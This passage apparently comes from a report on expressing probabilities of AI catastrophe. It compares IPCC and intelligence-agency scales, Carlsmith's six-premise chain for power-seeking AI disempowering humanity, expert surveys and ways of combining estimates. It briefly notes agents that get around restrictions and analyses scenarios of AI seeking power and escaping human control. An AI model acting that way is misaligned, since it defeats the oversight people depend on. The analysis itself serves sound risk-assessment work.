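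The team could not add that the catastrophe is "very unlikely" or "about as likely as not". It should also avoid writing that it has "low confidence" that AI will cause a catastrophe. Many readers would find this reassuring, although low confidence in a claim means only that the support for it is weak. The support for the claim that no catastrophe will happen may be just as weak.

Authors may be able to get around criterion A, because criteria D, E and F all accept expert judgment as a basis for numbers. MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks over the years 2025 to 2030, and published the averages. These averages look like the distribution that criterion F calls for. But authors should have high or very high confidence in a distribution before they publish it, and a survey can't provide that confidence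 when the experts disagree about how the event would come about. If half the experts answered 0.1% and half answered 25%, the average would be about 12.5%. A team that reported this average as "unlikely" would hide the disagreement and publish a number that nobody in the survey believed. It could still report, with high confidence, that the experts' estimates differ by a factor of hundreds.

The paired scales therefore let authors say a lot about present AI behavior, a moderate amount about what AI contributes to known dangers, and very little about the size of the worst risk. For the worst risk, "limited evidence, low agreement" is still better than the United Nations panel's "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader of "may" cannot tell whether the authors know more than they have written. The IPCC wording makes clear that they don't, and the traceable account shows why. It still doesn't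 tell a minister how large the risk is. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to discuss severe and irreversible outcomes qualitatively when they can't quantify them, so a team that uses criterion A should include that discussion with the label.

### Adopting the words without the rules

*AIS terminology proposal standardize terms for probability*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, particularly in public writing about risk. It argues that researchers already use words like "likely" in such writing, so they might as well use them consistently. The IPCC's terms are an obvious choice because climate scientists have used and refined them for decades on a subject that was just as controversial. The post recommends the terms only where words read more naturally, and its author thinks numbers are better more often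 than not.

This would improve on undefined words such as Anthropic's "very low". But the proposal adopts only the likelihood table. It leaves out evidence, agreement and confidence, and the criteria for when a likelihood is appropriate. A researcher could follow it fully and still describe a guess about extinction as "very unlikely", which IPCC authors could not do.

The post concedes that the terms are weak at the extremes. AI researchers sometimes discuss probabilities much closer to 0 or 100% than the table can distinguish. If "virtually certain" means 99 to 100%, there is no separate term for 99.99%. The post suggests using numbers in such cases.

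The term "exceptionally unlikely" covers every probability from 0 to 1%. This is a serious limitation for catastrophic risks, because much of the argument is about probabilities at the bottom of the scale. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive and a one-in-a-million chance get the same term, although the expected deaths, about 80 million and 8,000, differ by a factor of 10,000.

The terms for larger probabilities can mislead in a different way. On the IPCC scale, a 25% chance of human extinction is "unlikely" and a 0.1% chance is "exceptionally unlikely". A government whose advisers called extinction "unlikely" might well relax, even if they meant a one in four chance. Because the ranges overlap, someone who believes the chance is 0.1% could also correctly call it "unlikely", and would then appear to agree with someone who believes it is 25%.

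A reader of the proposal suggested printing the number in parentheses after the term, as in "likely (75%)". The author agreed that this is often an improvement. It deals with both problems, though the term then adds little to the number. Readers still need the confidence scale to tell whether anyone has good grounds for the number.

### Scales for judgments without simulations

Climate scientists have models to produce many of their likelihoods, but intelligence analysts usually don't, which puts them closer to people assessing AI. They can't run a thousand simulations of whether a government will invade its neighbor, and they work from partial information, some of which an adversary may have planted. American and British analysts also use two scales despite these limits.

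The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015. The British rules come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose likelihood scale is called the probability yardstick.

| ICD 203 term | Range | UK yardstick term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
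| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

In both countries, analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low. American analysts must explain why they are uncertain, such as thin sources, missing information or reliance on an assumption. Where appropriate, they should also name developments that would change their level of uncertainty. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two.

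Intelligence analysts can give a likelihood even when their confidence is low, which IPCC authors generally avoid. In January 2025, for example, the CIA judged with low confidence that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature. Under rules like these, the third AI claim could include a likelihood: "A global catastrophe from loss of control this century is very unlikely. Confidence in this judgment is low, because no such event has occurred and experts disagree about how one would happen." Two analysts with estimates of 0.1% and 25% would also have to use different words, since the ranges in these systems don't overlap.

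This seems to suit AI better than the IPCC's rules when a decision can't wait, because it gives the minister an estimate and a warning about it. But the warning is vague. "Low confidence" doesn't indicate whether the true probability might be twice the stated one or a hundredth of it. The intelligence scales are also coarser than the IPCC's at the low end, as a reader of *AIS terminology proposal standardize terms for probability* noted about the yardstick. The yardstick's lowest category runs up to 5%, and the lowest American category starts at 1%, so the skeptics' 0.1% is below the American scale. These ranges suit questions like whether a government will fall this year. Few intelligence judgments depend on the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, but decisions about extinction risks often do.

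British officials outside the intelligence agencies often use the yardstick too, so an AI assessment written for the UK government may well contain its terms. Authors should therefore state which scale they are using. Of the three scales, only the IPCC's allows "unlikely" to mean 5%.

### How IPCC authors have used the scales

Paired scales can still fail in practice if busy people apply them inconsistently. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, cites two counts of the likelihood and confidence terms in IPCC reports, by Mach and colleagues in 2017 and Janzwood in 2020. Both found that authors were using the terms more often. The summaries for policymakers contained about 4 terms per page in the 2007 assessment and about 11 in two special reports from 2019. Consistency did not improve as much. Physical scientists preferred likelihood terms, while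 people writing about impacts preferred confidence terms, and chapters within one report differed in ways that the evidence alone didn't explain.

Fourteen people who had worked on the 2019 reports or helped to oversee the process gave interviews about how they used the scales, and they didn't agree on what the scales meant. Most treated a likelihood as the output of a model and confidence as a judgment about whether to believe it. At least one treated "very likely" and "very high confidence" as expressing the same degree of trust. Most thought that evidence and agreement determined the level of confidence almost mechanically, but two thought that a confidence rating also committed the authors personally. A team working on glaciers had lowered its rating to medium confidence because its models were simple, and one of its members admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Some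 authors added the ratings at the very end, under deadline pressure. (Whether the two scales are even logically compatible is a separate dispute.)

The findings that authors left out may be a bigger problem for AI than the ones they rated inconsistently. Statements with low confidence or limited evidence were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries, which is where most policymakers look. Criterion A allows only evidence and agreement terms, and these made up none of the uncertainty language in the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, and 1.5% and 0.5% in the summaries of the two 2019 reports. Authors said they left such findings out because space was short and governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) collects 8,094 sentences with a confidence rating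 from the Sixth Assessment and notes that "very low confidence" was largely missing from final reports.

If an AI panel followed the same habits, its finding on loss of control would appear deep in a chapter and ministers would never see it. *Uncertainty* describes a similar problem in the 2007 assessment, which left the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets out of its sea level projections and only noted the omission. A city that builds its levees for the middle of the projected range could then be badly unprepared. The 2010 guidance responded to such omissions by encouraging authors to report extreme outcomes, but the later summaries show that the pressure to leave them out is strong.

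Governments can also exploit the scales. National delegates approve each IPCC summary sentence by sentence, and in the 2021 session Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly challenged wording that was not in the official vocabulary, including "dominant" and the use of "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate. Some of these objections led to edits, and *Uncertainty* interprets the persistent challenges as a way of slowing the proceedings and raising doubts. Germany's delegates, by contrast, argued that established facts need no rating. An AI panel whose reports needed government approval could expect similar challenges to its wording, especially from countries with large AI industries.

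*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* objects that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgment instead of a transparent process that others could repeat. It proposes basing them on systematic reviews, which use fixed rules to collect and grade all the studies on a question. This could suit the claim that agents get around restrictions and, increasingly, claims about what AI contributes to biological work. It would do little for loss of control, because there are hardly any relevant studies to collect.

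Most of the authors who gave interviews considered the scales reasonably effective and asked mainly for better training and clearer instructions. Even inconsistent ratings can be informative. Lacombe and colleagues hid the ratings and asked three college-educated people without climate expertise to guess them from the sentences. The guesses were right 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses among four options, so the ratings gave these readers information that they mostly could not get from the sentences alone. Three people is a very small sample, but the result fits the common complaint that experts' prose sounds equally sure of everything.

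A Future Earth commentary complained that "(medium confidence)" at the end of a long sentence about climate tipping points could apply to any of several claims in it. Future Earth put such criticisms to two specialists in risk communication. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, had "a lot of sympathy" with the attempt to report both probabilities and confidence in the underlying evidence. James Painter, who studied how journalists report climate risks, thought that readers understand probabilities more easily than confidence levels but need both. Policymakers may stop worrying about a disaster if they are told only that its probability is low. Painter expected them to take more notice if they also heard that scientists were highly confident that its effects would be severe.

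This reply is persuasive for tipping points, where scientists were willing to call abrupt change this century unlikely. A panel that applied the IPCC's rules to loss of control over AI could express high confidence that a global catastrophe would be terrible, which nobody disputes, but it could not tell policymakers whether the probability was low.

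## The case for stating a numerical probability

A panel that followed the IPCC's rules could tell a minister that the evidence on loss of control is limited and that experts disagree about it, but the minister would still have to decide whether to pay for precautions. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. If that chance is 0.2%, the expected damage is $20 billion and the measure saves half of it, so the measure is worth its cost at any chance above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no one has stated a probability.

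The main argument for stating a number is that people often bet on the future anyway, and it seems better to write the odds down where others can criticize them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that people's actions often express such bets even when nobody has made an explicit forecast. The argument doesn't prove that the minister has a precise probability in mind, because the decision reveals only whether the minister's estimate is above or below 0.2%. But often that is all a decision requires. The measure isn't worth its cost at the skeptics' 0.1%, but it is well worth it at the concerned group's 25%.

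Stating probabilities as numbers also reveals disagreements that words hide. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked the reviewers of Carlsmith's report for rough probabilities, which it preferred to words like "plausible" and "significant risk".

Finally, people can score numerical forecasts against what happens. An estimate of catastrophe by 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful, but the person who made it can also forecast events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, and a good record on those is at least some evidence of judgment. People disagree about how strong that evidence is, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy.

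### From premises to a probability

A report by Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, is one of the clearest examples of turning an argument into a probability. It concerns AI systems that seek power over people because something is wrong with their objectives. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

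| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
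| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith briefly explains each figure. For example, he gives the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. People might well contain the problem at that point.

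Carlsmith calls the 5% estimate highly unstable. The central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind, and using low or high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%. Anyone who quotes the 5% as a measurement is therefore misusing it.

The separate steps are more useful than the total, because a reader can change one and see what happens. Someone who has watched AI advance since 2021 and now considers the first premise practically certain can replace 65% with 100% and get 7.9%. (That person should probably revise later premises too, since Carlsmith's estimate of how hard it would be to build safe systems assumed that researchers might have decades to work on the problem.)

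Estimating each step separately also helps to locate a disagreement, which is not possible from the totals alone. A group of superforecasters, generalists with strong records on shorter-term questions, later considered the same premises and put the whole chain at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Their estimates for the last three steps were much lower than his, at 25%, 5% and 40%. The ratio between the estimates was largest on the fifth step, which suggests that they and Carlsmith should discuss whether people could contain misbehaving AI systems.

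### Objections to long chains

People are reluctant to call anything 98% likely, so each premise they add tends to lower the product of their estimates. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, even though they considered each step likely. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith tried to check whether using many premises had made the estimate too low by restating the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith admits that this is a weak test, because someone who already has the longer argument in mind will tend to reproduce its answer. A better reply is that using fewer premises can easily make an estimate too high if the outcome really does require six things to happen.

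The superforecasters' figures suggest that the problem is real. Their probabilities for the last three steps multiply to 0.5%, so the whole chain could not exceed 0.5% even if the first three steps were certain. Yet they put the whole chain at 1%. A group's estimates for the steps don't have to multiply exactly to its estimate for the whole chain, but readers can fairly ask which figures the group believed.

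The premises may also be correlated. Suppose building safe AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that three steps toward catastrophe each have a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 36.5%.

Carlsmith's method allows for correlation in principle, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In this example, a person who reasoned correctly would give the three steps 50%, 82% and 89%, because each step that happens is evidence that the problem is hard. In practice, people will probably raise the later figures too little. Carlsmith acknowledges that they may fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the later steps.

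A third objection is that a chain covers only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith agrees, and calls the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for scenarios in which one of the premises is false, which amounts to assuming a 1 to 2% chance of catastrophe if the chain fails. The total still leaves out disasters that don't involve power-seeking by AI, such as a small group of people using AI to take control.

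Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, considers Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. Some critics think the argument should instead list everything that has to go right for humanity to keep control. If six things must go right and each has a 90% chance, humanity has a 53% chance of keeping control and a 47% chance of losing it. Under this framing, avoiding extreme probabilities raises the risk estimate instead of lowering it. Neither framing is neutral, so anyone making such an estimate should probably try both and worry if the answers are far apart.

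These objections mostly imply that 5% is too low. Carlsmith also gives two reasons it might be too high. Detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed beforehand, and most of the people Carlsmith talked to about AI risk were already worried about it.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

An estimate can be wrong because its inputs are wrong or because the whole argument is. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for the second possibility:

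P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability stated in the argument, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed.

Imagine that a safety argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the risk is 1%. The total is then

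(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.000101

or about one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the argument's own figure, and 99% of it comes from the second term. If the author refined the calculation and got one in a billion, the total would hardly change. Checking the argument for mistakes would do far more to lower it.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most for very low estimates. If there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's argument is misguided, and the risk would then be 1%, Carlsmith's 5% estimate becomes 3%, which is well within the range he already considers reasonable. But suppose a developer claims that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If a flawed argument would mean a 1% risk, outside reviewers would have to be about 99.99% sure that the developer's argument has no serious flaw before the total risk came close to the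 claim.

Someone still has to estimate the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which by definition the argument can't provide. In the example, lowering that estimate from 1% to 0.01% would cut the total probability from one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000. The formula usefully makes this guess visible, but the answer depends heavily on it.

### What experts say when asked for numbers

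One person's estimate reflects that person's blind spots, so researchers often ask many people. In a typical expert elicitation, they define the outcome, collect private estimates and reasons, let participants see one another's reasons and revise their estimates, and then combine the results.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts repeatedly, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. One question asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel answered separately for a world of slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a world of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and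 physical tasks. These are the experts' median answers:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the rapid scenario as roughly five times as dangerous, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. Asking about each scenario separately also makes the results less ambiguous than a single figure, because readers can weight them by how fast they expect AI to advance. Someone who considered these two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at about 6%.

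The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Defining the outcomes this closely shows that experts can expect serious harm from AI and still put the chance of a global catastrophe in the low single digits. A report without numbers could describe both views as "AI may cause serious harm".

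Exact wording also lets people settle whether a forecast came true. The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't fulfill the forecast, because Anthropic had already released the models. The panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses will be easier to judge. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid.

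*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the MIT FutureTech survey in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, showing participants the previous round's answers and reasons each time. Of those recruited, 214 finished all three rounds. Participants rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

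"Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organizations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above.

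The 21.5% average has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which indicates how far the average might move if the researchers surveyed a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true risk probably lies in that range, since the experts could all be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the risks as if they were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated. Under that assumption, 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of catastrophe would give an 85% chance of at least one.

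Much of the gap between 21.5% for one risk by 2030 and the other panel's 0.08 to 1% for all of AI comes from the definitions, since 10% of the world's population is about 800 million people, not 1 million. The smaller disaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is a closer match, because it has the same $100 billion threshold. The experts gave it a one in four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all, which together with their 62% implies about 16%. This is lower than 21.5%, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count. The Delphi definition also includes intangible harms, so the match isn't exact, but the Delphi experts do seem to have been more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that their participants were not forecasters with proven records.

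### Bands and written assumptions

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long estimated the chance of accidents that have never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, they trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core, for example, estimate the probability of each failure, and combine the results. This works best when they know how often parts such as pumps and valves fail. AI developers can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never listed.

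Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, keep the method but ask for less precision. An assessor starts with some feature of an AI system, such as its knowledge of cybersecurity, and describes step by step how it could lead to harm. A simple case has three steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

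The assessor then places the result in one of nine likelihood bands. The highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and most of the others also span a factor of ten. A second scale rates severity in six levels, from at least one death to at least 500 million. Bands make the estimate easier to produce and don't imply more precision than the assessor has. They also suit catastrophic risks better than the IPCC's terms, which don't distinguish between probabilities below 1%.

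For every scenario, the assessor records the main assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. This record is much like the IPCC's traceable account, except that it accompanies a number even when the evidence is limited. A later reviewer can reject one assumption without redoing the whole assessment.

A workbook combines the likelihood and severity of each scenario into a risk level from 0 to 9. At the worst severity level, a 25% chance gives a 9 and a 0.1% chance gives an 8. Two estimates that differ 250-fold can therefore produce risk levels only one point apart, so readers should look at the likelihood bands as well as the final level. Good documentation doesn't make the estimates accurate, and the workbook was still an early version in its first user tests when Wisakanto and colleagues described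 it.

When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the team then records the highest remaining estimate. This guards against underestimating a risk, but the result will also tend to rise with team size, because a larger team is more likely to include someone with a very high estimate.

### Combining the estimates

Every survey needs a rule for combining many answers into one, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the answers do. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean. Another is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For 0.1% and 25%, the odds are 0.001 and 0.333. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 0.018, which converts back to a probability of 1.8%.

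The second column of results below is for a group in which nine people say 0.1% and one says 25%.

| Rule | One person at 0.1%, one at 25% | Nine people at 0.1%, one at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| Median | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Highest estimate | 25% | 25% |

A few high answers can raise the arithmetic mean substantially without changing the median. Extremely low answers strongly affect the geometric mean of odds, and a single answer of exactly zero would make the result zero. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's headline figures are medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means, which is another reason not to compare the two directly. None of these methods accounts for how much the experts rely on the same arguments, so a hundred similar answers may be little more informative than a few.

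*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, argues that the mean gives a misleading picture of AI risk. Its author asked 42 people from the AI risk community, including 14 self-described experts, about a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumes someone invents human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. When the same people estimated the overall risk directly, their average was higher, at 23.2%, as critics of long chains would predict.

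The author then built thousands of artificial forecasts by drawing a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplying the answers together. More than half of the results were below 3%, about 5% were 50% or higher, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

The results bunch at the low end because one very low answer is enough to make the whole forecast low, while a very high forecast requires high answers at every step. Six steps at 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of the six drops to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product falls to 1.3%. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, with a small chance that it is very high, and that funders should spend more on finding out which.

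That advice is sensible, but the 1.6% doesn't replace the 18.7% for someone deciding how much to spend on precautions today. If half the coins in a bag never land heads and the other half land heads 40% of the time, someone who flips a coin drawn at random has a 20% chance of heads, although no coin in the bag has that probability. Similarly, the arithmetic mean of the essay's artificial forecasts should be close to 18.7%, because the author drew each step independently. Most of those forecasts are low, but the high ones keep the mean at that level. Independent draws also ignore that people who are pessimistic about one step are likely to be pessimistic about the others, which would raise the mean.

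The best rule for combining estimates depends on why they differ. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable compromise if two people have looked at different evidence or made separate small errors of judgment. If they hold rival theories and only one can be right, the arithmetic mean is better because it gives each theory some chance of being true. The skeptics and the concerned group appear to hold rival theories of this kind. A minister who finds them equally credible should therefore act on about 12.6%, and one who considers the skeptics nine times as credible should act on about 2.6%. Whoever publishes a combined figure should also publish the separate estimates and the weights, so that ministers can recalculate it with different weights.

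## The case against publishing probabilities of AI catastrophe

A minister who acts on a combined estimate of 12.6% may have to defend an expensive measure to people who think the risk is close to zero. Telling them that experts gave 12.6% on average won't help much unless the experts can show where their figures came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the experts can't show this.

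Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of AI catastrophe, but they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing them, and they accept that companies may find them useful. Gold (2026) goes further in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a response to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Gold objected that most people would take this for an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event.

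### Induction, deduction and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by induction, by deduction, or by asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Induction estimates a probability from past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, the reference class. Choosing a different set of similar drivers might change the estimate by only 20% or so, but in politics the choice matters more. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro, which would have been unprecedented, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan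 and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

Deducing a probability requires a reliable model of the system. A poker player who can see six cards, four of them hearts, knows that 9 of the 46 unseen cards are hearts. The chance that the next card is a heart is therefore 9/46, or about 20%, and the player needs no record of past games to calculate it. Nobody has a model like this for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption weak, and it wouldn't help predict whether people keep control of AI.

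Without a validated model, probabilities of AI catastrophe rest on judgment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

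Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is no reason to trust someone's judgment about very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except when it is below 1%, and then says 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two common ways of grading forecasts are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. Being 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

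These huge numbers depend on the setup, in which the two forecasters differ on only 1% of the questions and never answer the same ones. A more direct test needs far fewer questions. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events should expect about ten of them to happen. If the events are really one-in-a-million risks, almost certainly none will. If 1% were correct, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. People can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but they still can't tell whether it carries over to AI catastrophe, which is so unlike the events in the test. The argument therefore depends mainly on the reference class problem.

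### How much a poor reference class matters

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the problem is a matter of degree, since no event is exactly like an earlier one. One commenter on their essay suggested using the closest reference classes available and widening the margin of error. Another proposed using encounters between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as a reference class.

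Wider margins work well when a question has natural limits. In titotal's example, someone who doesn't know Tanzania's population can still rule out 20 billion and 5,000. The probability of extinction has no obvious lower limit, and AI experts surveyed about the chance of extinction within five years gave answers from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Even a range that wide can be of some use. The high end largely determines the expected damage, so the main question is whether anyone has good grounds for it. A range can also settle some decisions. The skeptics and the concerned group would still disagree about the $10 billion safety measure, but both should support an equally effective measure costing $100 million, which would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.002%. A poor reference class widens an estimate, but that makes the estimate useless only for decisions whose break-even probability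 falls inside the range. Unfortunately, decisions about the most expensive and restrictive policies are often of this kind.

Treating ignorance as a reason for a high probability would also be a mistake. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or about 700 times lower.

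How researchers ask the question can matter even more. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A follow-up survey gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before asking for the risk as "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 30 million. At least one of these answers must be wrong by a factor of more than 700. Experts who have thought about the question for years may give steadier answers, but the gap is a good reason to distrust quick surveys.

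### Asteroids as a comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor cite asteroid strikes as an extinction risk that scientists can estimate properly. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

This is a good example of what a well-founded probability requires, but it is too strict a standard for policy. Governments have to prepare for wars and terrorist attacks, whose probabilities don't meet that standard. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

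One commenter contrasts AI with asteroids, which approach the Earth whatever people do. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid with no human response, and then how much a deflection program would reduce it. People build AI, so without human activity the risk from it is zero. There is no obvious baseline of AI development without safety work either, since companies need controllable systems to have something to sell. Readers therefore can't tell from a bare probability of AI catastrophe how much a given policy would help. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, because forecasters can state what they assume about policy and the pace of progress.

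### Unearned authority

Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for evidence when they hear a probability of AI catastrophe. People would ask if the two announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. They think the difference arises because most probabilities come from a tested method, so people assume that the ones about AI do too. Some people who give these numbers agree that there is no such method. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", a warning that is easy to leave out when repeating his number.

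People also lose track of which outcome and time period a probability refers to. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's estimate for the next decade and, a few lines later, describes it as the chance of destruction by 2030. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10 to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction, a much narrower outcome. If a critic of these numbers and a specialist institute describe them this loosely, busy officials will too.

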